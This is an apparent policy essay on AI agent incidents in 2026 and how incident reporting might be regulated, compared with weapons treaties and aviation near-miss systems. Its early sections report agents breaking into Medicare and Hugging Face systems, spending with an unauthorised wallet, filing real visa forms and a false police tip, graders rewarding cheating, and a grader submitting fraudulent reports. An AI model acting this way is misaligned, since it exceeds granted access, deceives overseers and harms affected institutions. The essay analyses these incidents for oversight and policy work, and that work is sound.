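On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of models misbehaving during training or testing, for example by hiding mistakes, inventing data or acting without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). It also introduced a process for reporting such problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it had published 19 cases in total, dating from January to 6 October. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to find or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

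In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and an AI system grading its work during training marked some of the resulting answers correct. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the grader rewards, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that rewarded cheating also explains the Hugging Face breach. On 26 June, a different agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out only in September. In the October case, a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

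The 19 cases do not show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI found them and decided how to present them. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but a list of published cases gives only a minimum, as a list of recorded casualties does.

### Australia's Medicare portal

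The case with the best-documented dates is the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

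OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). The known harm was therefore modest, although three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

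### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

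In July an Anthropic model had also filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, writing "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The company found this in late September too and notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted any officers, but the police criticised the delay (Bonifacic, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic has since revised how it runs its evaluations (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

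### Three delays

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | First notice or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | By 16 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July |
| Three organisations breached by Claude models | From April | Anthropic, after 23 July | Public statement on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Email on 10 September |
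| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | Published in mid-October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | 7 October |

Information about an incident can be late because the company is slow to notice what its agent did, slow to tell the people affected, or because those people are slow to pass the news on. All three delays occurred in the Medicare case. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, so 83 days passed before Services Australia could have known. The Australian public heard 13 days later.

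Reporting deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they shorten only the delay between detection and notice. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours, the agency would have received the email on about 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. For the police tip, detection took about two months and notice took at most a couple of weeks. In both cases, faster detection would have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

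Detecting incidents depends on monitoring, which companies mostly leave to other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that using AI for monitoring had become industry practice because the tests produce too much data for people to read. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic and has blocked models from the live internet during both. If these measures work, they should help more than any reporting deadline. Databases built from press reports could not have helped much, because in most of these cases only the company had the logs.

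### What the law required

The United States had no general law requiring AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. According to Merken and Scarcella, rules for all industries require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule covers an AI agent sending the police a false tip.

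Three sets of rules did apply specifically to AI developers, or will soon.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
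| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice |

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September. That is consistent with the law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is hurt, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The state had in effect adopted a case definition for disasters larger than the incidents that happened.

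New York's deadline is much shorter, but its law keeps the reports from the public. It also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that the law identifies advanced models by the money and computing power spent on training them, which doesn't indicate what an agent can do once someone gives it tools. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could run a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an openly published model may never hear about such an incident, so Matias and Zhang want duties that also cover companies that deploy agents.

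In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is injured, which may help to explain why OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident even though it fell below California's threshold. But GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons.

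The AI Act itself sets separate reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It allows two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, ten for a death and fifteen for other incidents. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The reporting deadlines will have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. The postponement did not affect general-purpose models, so it would not have changed the reporting of any of the incidents above.

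### Washington's demand for disclosure

The Trump administration had relied on voluntary commitments, which it obtained from the leading AI companies in September. The day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House task force on AI said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage, and called this process "not optional". But Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not mention penalties or means of enforcement. It is an official demand rather than a law, though companies that want government contracts have reasons to comply.

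At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. On 16 October the federal standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and CISA, which protects civilian networks, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence", the administration's term, and sets out ten voluntary practices, including limiting an agent's access, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

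The guidance's most useful contribution is a case definition. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits its operator has imposed, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking count as instructed, so they belong in a different category. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as when a tester discovers that a sandbox is connected to the internet before any agent has used the connection.

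The definition suits the Anthropic cases better than a test based on harm would. The visa applications harmed hardly anyone, so a database that requires actual harm might leave them out. Under the guidance they are plainly control incidents, because the model acted outside the limits of its task. The Gemini chatbot's abusive message to a student would be outside the definition, because no agent broke a control. The guidance leaves a shared scale of severity to future work. Without one, an invented visa application and a breach of a hospital would count equally.

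The agencies also recommended that companies work with independent auditors and warned them not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. CyberScoop reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than on established security firms. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work without a common standard to check against.

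### Candid reports and lawsuits

GovAI's seven recommendations would fill most of the gaps in the state and EU rules.

1. Require companies to report near misses, as airlines do.
2. Cover training, evaluation and internal use, which is where nearly all of the 2026 incidents happened.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary, and its limited scope left important questions open.
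4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face did not name OpenAI when it announced the intrusion.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The sixth is the hardest to design because of the risk of lawsuits, which McGregor blames for companies' silence. Hoefer adds that the most useful details, such as when the company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, are also the most damaging in court. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, proposed protecting companies from liability that results from taking part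 in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

A safe harbour would be unfair if it stopped victims from claiming compensation. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the company's report out of evidence while still letting victims sue and demand the underlying logs. Companies could then report frankly at less risk, but would still be responsible for what their agents did. This would also make GovAI's fifth recommendation more important, because victims would need the preserved data.

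Confidentiality creates a similar problem. If New York receives candid reports but never publishes anything from them, outsiders cannot check whether incidents are becoming more frequent. California's law is a reasonable compromise because it requires the state to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. UN casualty recorders strike a similar balance when they protect witnesses.

### What the incidents changed

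Some of the reporting arrangements, including the California and EU rules, were in force before the breaches. The leading developers had also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but none of those categories clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company's systems by itself. In May 2026 the same developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That month NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

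The incidents led to the task force's demand and the federal guidance on agents, and they prompted companies to search their logs and publish what they found. Each company's disclosure also encouraged others to disclose, and Anthropic's review came two days after OpenAI's confirmation. Because companies were looking harder for incidents as the number of published cases rose, the increase is hard to interpret.

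There were fewer limits on development, and the companies set them. OpenAI isolated the research model at the centre of the Hugging Face breach and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. In September it conceded, against its commercial interest, that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But OpenAI could end its delay whenever it was satisfied. Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it could guarantee that such incidents would not recur. In Congress, senators were considering a requirement that AI companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and another bill would require them to report dangerous behaviour. Neither was law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in mid-September.

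*On using crises to shift political will for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Hugging Face breach had little effect on politicians because the victim was another AI company, and that a breach of a hospital, airport or government agency would have affected them more. The later cases partly support this. The White House made its demand within a day of hearing from Anthropic about government systems. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a task force and a rapid review, and became more determined to pass an AI safety law in 2027. However, the American task force was only days old in October and looking for work to take on, so the type of victim may not be the whole explanation. Neither government responded by limiting how companies train or release models.

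International steps have been small. Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The British institute published what it had found in an American company's model, and OpenAI notified the EU. Each step was either a decision by an individual government or company, or a duty under one region's law. An American company whose agent breaks into a foreign government's system still has no common international channel for reporting it, so OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

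## What the cases share and where they differ

The nonbinding federal guidance on AI agents came out three months after the Hugging Face breach became public. The mine ban took six years and binds more than 150 states. The table compares them with the other cases, counting the years from the first systematic study available to outsiders until the rule was adopted.

| Case and date of rule | Evidence, and who collected it | How supporters framed the harm | What states or companies stood to lose | Forum | Years | Strength of rule |
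|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Shots into carcasses; a surgeon | Needless cruelty to soldiers | Little, except for Britain | Hague conference, by vote | 1 | Ban, at first only in wars between members |
| Nuclear tests in the air, 1963 | Strontium-90 in milk and teeth; government laboratories and volunteers | Poison in children's bodies | Little, since tests could move underground | Talks between three powers | 6 | Binding, but exempts underground tests |
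| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Burn injuries; doctors and UN experts | Agonising wounds, burning towns | A great deal | CCW, by consensus | 8 | Limits on use near civilians |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Medical forecasts; specialists the ICRC convened | Incurable blindness | Little | CCW, by consensus | 2 | Ban on use and transfer |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Hospital records and surveys; surgeons and human rights groups | An epidemic of injuries to civilians | A moderate amount, more for states that fear invasion | Separate conference | 6 | Full ban, which five states have left |
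| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Casualty lists and failure rates; aid groups and deminers | Duds that kill after the war | A moderate amount | Separate conference | 2 | Ban with narrow exceptions, without the largest owners |
| Small arms, 2013 | Estimates of deaths; researchers and charities | Abuse, crime and poverty | A great deal | UN conferences, then a General Assembly vote | 12 | Limits on transfers |
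| Explosive weapons in towns, 2022 | Counts from the news; a charity | Civilians as nine in ten casualties | A great deal | Separate talks | 11 | Political declaration |
| Autonomous weapons, no rule yet | Few confirmed cases; the ICRC and campaigners | Machines that decide to kill | A great deal | CCW, by consensus | 13 so far, counted from 2013, when CCW members took up the subject | None |
| Nudification apps, 2026 | Counts of images; researchers and campaign groups | Sexual abuse of real women and girls | Little | EU, by majority | 3 | Ban with large fines |
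| AI agents' breaches, 2026 | Logs; the companies themselves | Loss of control over software | A great deal | US agencies | 0.25 | Voluntary guidance |

The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen 2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns, notes that the ICRC was already singling out mines as a grave humanitarian problem in the 1950s, which would make the delay for mines about 40 years. Counting from the harm that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch documented in Kosovo would make the delay for cluster munitions nine years instead of two. But no reasonable starting date shows that more evidence brings a stronger rule sooner. One ban followed a single surgeon's experiments and another followed the published findings of a few expert meetings, each within a year or two. Small arms and explosive weapons, which have killed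 the most people, got weak rules after more than a decade.

### Two weapons with long records and weak rules

Small arms are guns that one person or a small crew can carry. Around 2001, a widely quoted estimate put deaths from them at half a million a year, in wars, murders and suicides. Researchers later thought the wartime part was too high, but even with a lower wartime figure, the total was many times the toll of mines.

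Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch tried to start a campaign on guns after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but other groups were busy with landmines. Eight organisations founded a network in October 1998 but disagreed about what sort of problem guns were. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, some members argued from human rights, others from economic development or conflict prevention. Human Rights Watch also worried about the American gun lobby.

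In July 2001 a UN conference agreed by consensus on a programme of action against the illegal trade in small arms. Governments promised to mark guns so that police could trace them, and to guard or destroy surplus stocks. The programme is not legally binding, and the United States kept limits on civilian ownership out of it.

Amnesty and Oxfam then campaigned for a treaty on arms sales. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids governments from transferring arms they know will be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and requires them to assess the risks of other exports. It doesn't ban any weapon, and Russia and the United States have not ratified it.

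Incendiary weapons, such as napalm and flamethrowers, set fire to people and things. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) describes their burns, which cause severe pain, need intensive care and may kill long after the attack. Britain proposed a ban at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, reportedly with universal support, but the conference collapsed. In 1972 UN experts reported on napalm, and newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a naked, burned Vietnamese girl running from an air strike. Many governments then wanted a ban.

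The 1980 CCW protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits dropping them from aircraft on military targets among concentrations of civilians. Armies may still fire them from the ground if the target is clearly separate from civilians and they take precautions. Watts points out that the protocol does not protect soldiers, who can suffer the same burns. It also covers only weapons "primarily designed" to burn, so it excludes white phosphorus shells that armies buy to make smoke. The mine ban's negotiators removed the word "primarily" from their treaty. Many states have asked to discuss these gaps, but Russia and a few others have used the consensus rule to block this.

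### Injuries that are easy to trace

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when few steps separate the harm from whoever caused it. Farmers who lose legs to mines and children hurt by bomblets they pick up fit this description well. Autonomous weapons fit it poorly because there are few, if any, confirmed victims.

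Napalm burns and gunshot wounds can be traced to a weapon as easily as mine injuries, but they led to weak rules. Fallout passed through rain, grass and milk before causing cancers that no doctor could trace to it, but governments still stopped testing in the atmosphere.

The explanation works better if the evidence has to trace the harm to the weapon rather than to the person using it, as it does with a mine left over from a war. Somebody always chooses to fire a rifle, and somebody chooses where to drop napalm. Governments that wanted to keep those weapons could offer rules about the choices instead, covering who may buy guns and where aircraft may drop incendiary weapons.

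### Older taboos

Richard Price, another political scientist, attributed the mine ban to how campaigners linked mines with weapons that people already abhorred, above all poison gas. The campaigners did this deliberately, and supporters of the laser ban did something similar when they put a picture of soldiers blinded by gas on a brochure. In the nudification debate, existing law on child abuse images had much the same effect.

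Comparisons like these sometimes achieve little. The ICRC's 1956 draft rules grouped incendiary weapons with nuclear, chemical and bacteriological ones, as weapons whose effects armies could not control well enough to protect civilians. Watts records that states still chose to restrict incendiary weapons rather than ban them.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen suggest, more simply, that the campaigns sound alike because campaigners reuse the arguments they know. The small arms campaign borrowed much of the language of the mines campaign, even though the charge of indiscriminate harm suits guns badly, since soldiers can aim them at a particular person. The campaign against nuclear weapons began in 2007 with slogans such as "Peace Not War". It changed to a humanitarian case in 2010, as veterans of the cluster munitions campaign became free to join. In 2017 it won a treaty that bans nuclear weapons,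 but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Who picks the issues

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had ignored at least as many weapons as they had got banned. She concluded that a few well-connected organisations shape the agenda. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, she considered the ICRC and Human Rights Watch the two most powerful. Autonomous weapons seem to fit her explanation. According to *The Politics of Advocacy* in World Politics Review, academics had been raising the alarm since 2004, but other campaigners virtually ignored them until Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012.

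Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen dispute this history. Article 36, a small British group, publicly called for a ban in March 2012, eight months before that report appeared. The ICRC endorsed a mine ban only in February 1994, 16 months after six other organisations had founded the campaign. In their view, the people who matter are a small group of specialists who move between organisations and look for a new target when a campaign ends. The campaign on explosive weapons, for instance, began seven months after the cluster munitions convention took effect. The timing fits their view, but groups with similar aims would often work together even if nobody were thinking of their career.

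Whichever account is right, a weapon that no organisation takes up never reaches negotiation, and so cannot appear in the table. Adding small arms and incendiary weapons corrects only part of that bias. Both accounts also explain little about results. Many of the groups that won the bans on mines and cluster munitions also campaigned on small arms, explosive weapons and autonomous weapons, with much less success.

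### What states stood to lose

Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve officer, thinks the most important factor is how well a weapon works. By his reading of the record, states have "rarely been willing to forfeit the service of a truly effective weapon". He distinguishes weapons that can win a war, such as nuclear weapons, from those that can reach an enemy no other weapon can. Flame weapons can reach around corners and into bunkers, which in his view largely explains why the rule on them is weak.

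The table fits this view. There was a binding ban wherever states or companies stood to lose little, and a partial rule, a voluntary one or nothing wherever they stood to lose a great deal. But the fit looks closer than it is, because people tend to call a weapon useless after states have given it up. In 1994 the officers whom the ICRC consulted agreed that mines had no viable alternative, but within four years 121 governments had signed the ban.

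Watts's forecast about autonomous weapons shows the same difficulty. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), he judged that states were unlikely to accept a specific rule or a ban soon, and that forecast has held for ten years. He gave uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness as a main reason for states' resistance, but his earlier article had found that weapons of questionable effectiveness were often easy to regulate. The war in Ukraine has since made drones that find their targets without a radio link look more useful, and governments are still resisting.

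Asking whether something else could do the weapon's job is more informative. After the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, armies still had jacketed ones. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and soldiers barred from using blinding lasers still had guns. States that gave up antipersonnel mines kept directional mines that a soldier sets off himself, and the cluster munitions convention allows shells with a few target-seeking bomblets. Makers of image generators can keep selling them with safeguards. Rifles have no comparable replacement, and a drone that needs a pilot is a poor substitute for one that works through jamming.

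The forum also affects the outcome, independently of the weapon's value. The CCW, which decides by consensus, banned blinding lasers, a weapon few states wanted, but only restricted incendiary weapons, which many states wanted. Separate conferences and the General Assembly produced stronger texts than the reluctant states would have accepted, and those states mostly stayed out. Such conferences also need a host. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists strategic partners among the key factors in success, along with money, policy uncertainty and a chance to reframe the issue. Canada played that role for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. In 2019 Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found no such government behind the campaign on autonomous weapons.

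States outside a treaty may still change their conduct. *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners and American politicians used facts about mine injuries to draw officials into repeated debate, until the Obama administration said in 2014 that it would follow almost all of the ban. Although the evidence about injuries had not changed, the next administration dropped that policy, its successor restored it, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

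### What the evidence was for

Evidence did several separate jobs in these cases, and they called for different degrees of precision.

A clear pattern of injury was usually enough to get an issue onto the agenda. The surgeons' account of what a buried mine does to a leg came from a few hospitals. The figure of 110 million buried mines was a guess, but that did little harm to the campaign for a ban. Numbers mattered more where the injury was familiar. Everyone knows that bombs kill, so the campaign on explosive weapons depended on the finding that nine in ten casualties in towns were civilians.

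Answering a claim that a weapon was useful or reliable required a rate or a comparison, and a longer list of victims would not have helped. The Lebanese study of the M85 bomblet covered only three sites, but that was enough to show that the claimed failure rate was wrong, and the study did not need to establish the true rate. The ICRC's study of whether armies needed mines used no casualty figures.

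Negotiators had to know how a device hurts people in order to define what the treaty would ban. Maslen and Herby report that Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be confined to combatants, and that the other delegations refused partly because they did not believe any existed. Some delegations also argued that the treaty should treat an anti-tank mine as an antipersonnel mine if merely touching it would set it off, because it would endanger innocent passers-by. The total number of victims was irrelevant to both questions. A total can even be misleading. For example, the EU's ban does not cover many of the three million images from Grok.

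Precise records mattered most for checking compliance. A report that a government has laid new mines needs a place, a date and a type of device. Jody Williams, who coordinated the mines campaign, writes in the foreword to a history by UNODA (2019) that the campaign was the first civil society group to monitor a treaty in practice. By then, 92 member states had destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, a total that outsiders could compare with governments' declarations. Williams also credits the ban with changing the behavior of major powers that never joined, some of which stopped exports or destroyed stocks. She is hardly neutral, and in 2025 five members announced that they were leaving, though they had to do so publicly.

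Nobody collects yearly reports of breaches of the ban on expanding bullets, as Landmine Monitor does for landmines. In 2003 Coupland and Loye knew of no proven breach, but without such reports an army could have broken the rule unnoticed. Trabucco, a scholar of military law, uses the ban as an example of how fragile such rules are when enforcement is weak.

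## Whether small incidents can bring rules before a disaster

Most weapons treaties came too late for the people whose injuries had led to them. Supporters of AI rules hope to do better by acting on smaller events, such as the agents' breaches of 2026, before an AI system kills large numbers of people. Small failures are more common than disasters, so investigators get more chances to find a fault before it causes one. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that governments are bad at acting on forecasts, and that an incident lets campaigners ask governments to respond to "demonstrated failures" instead.

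### The mountain near Dulles

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a controller's clearance on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early. They narrowly missed a mountain and learned how close they had come only after landing, according to NASA's *Safety Depends on "Lessons Learned"* (2006). The crew reported the mistake to United, which warned its pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, recalls in *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

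Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place. The aircraft hit the mountain and all 92 people on board died. The NTSB's accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia*, gave the early descent as the probable cause and traced it to unclear air traffic control procedures.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975, but Connell says it received no reports. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could penalise them. Their union proposed that NASA, which studies aviation but does not regulate it, collect the reports instead, and NASA began doing so in April 1976. Its staff remove anything that could identify the person reporting. The FAA pays for the system and protects pilots from penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

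In the first three months NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. It got replies to 108 of the alerts, and in 70 cases someone was taking action, according to Billings, a NASA scientist. By 2026 the totals had passed 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The reports also helped change what controllers say. Before clearing pilots for an approach, controllers now often tell them which altitude to maintain, which removes the ambiguity that misled both crews in 1974.

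In this standard example of learning from near misses, the near miss did not bring about the reform. The FAA had United's warning for weeks but changed the system only after 92 people died. The warning did shape the reform, because investigators could show that one airline had known about the hazard and had no way to tell the others. NASA also concedes that nobody can count the accidents its system has prevented. The case is good evidence that a reporting system can find hazards, but weaker evidence that a near miss will persuade a government to build one.

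### What nine industries learned

Other industries have tried similar systems, with mixed results. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine in the United States, covering nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A hospital that recorded only injuries would have missed most of the incidents its staff could learn from.

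Wei and Heim found that a single system can rarely both teach an industry about its failures and punish those responsible. People who fear a fine don't volunteer information. Regulators therefore usually make companies report deaths and serious injuries, while separate voluntary systems collect near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from American health care that voluntary reporting alone is not enough, because it missed many incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

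Compulsory reporting works better when the definition of a reportable incident has no loopholes. American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general had about 10 per cent fewer complaints of identity theft. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. Closing that loophole cut complaints about breaches by a further 13 per cent.

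The experience of American railways suggests that aviation's reporting system may be hard to copy. The railways also have a confidential system run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined it, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Having a trusted, neutral recipient for reports was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely and keep technical details secret. AI companies also have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of the aviation programmes, and AI products are used in so many fields that no single group of professionals would see most of the failures.

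That doubt seems justified for a purely voluntary scheme. The 2026 incidents suggest a mixed scheme, in which developers must report any agent that gets past its limits and can report lesser problems in confidence. Other fields also track events that harmed nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a US National Institutes of Health rule that counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules use near-miss data to manage risk.

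### Chernobyl and the ozone layer

Reactor No. 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident for two days, and the first alarm abroad came from a Swedish nuclear plant that had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that obliges a government to notify any country that a nuclear accident may affect. It entered into force a month later.

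Negotiators could work that fast because much of the content already existed. A smaller accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had helped prompt the International Atomic Energy Agency to write voluntary guidelines on when and how to report a release, which it published in 1985. The disaster led states to make much of that text law.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is better evidence that states can act in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 based on that chemistry. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Two years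 later, in the Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop using them.

No doctor could have identified particular people whom the ozone loss had made ill. The measured loss only partly explains the treaty, though. Scientists had not yet proved what caused the Antarctic hole, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later played down its influence on the talks. Negotiators relied more on the chemistry and on forecasts of skin cancer. Only a few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

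Three features made the ozone evidence persuasive, and they are useful tests for any measure of AI risk. Scientists understood how the gas caused the harm. They had a baseline, because the Antarctic station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. And the people who measured the ozone did not work for the companies that made the gas.

### Openings for new rules

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately in Washington. A crisis or an election can bring them together for a short time, opening what he called a policy window. Advocates who have no proposal ready when it opens usually miss it.

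Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare and at least potentially harmful, with policymakers and the public learning of it at almost the same time. Such an event need not kill anyone. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil killed seabirds and closed fisheries but did not kill people. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the next year.

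By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was a focusing event, but most AI harms are not. If a credit-scoring model treats some applicants unfairly for years, there is no single day when everyone hears about it. People can also interpret even a sudden event differently. Supporters of nuclear power could say Three Mile Island proved that the reactor's containment worked, while opponents saw how close it had come to failing.

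### The argument over AI warning shots

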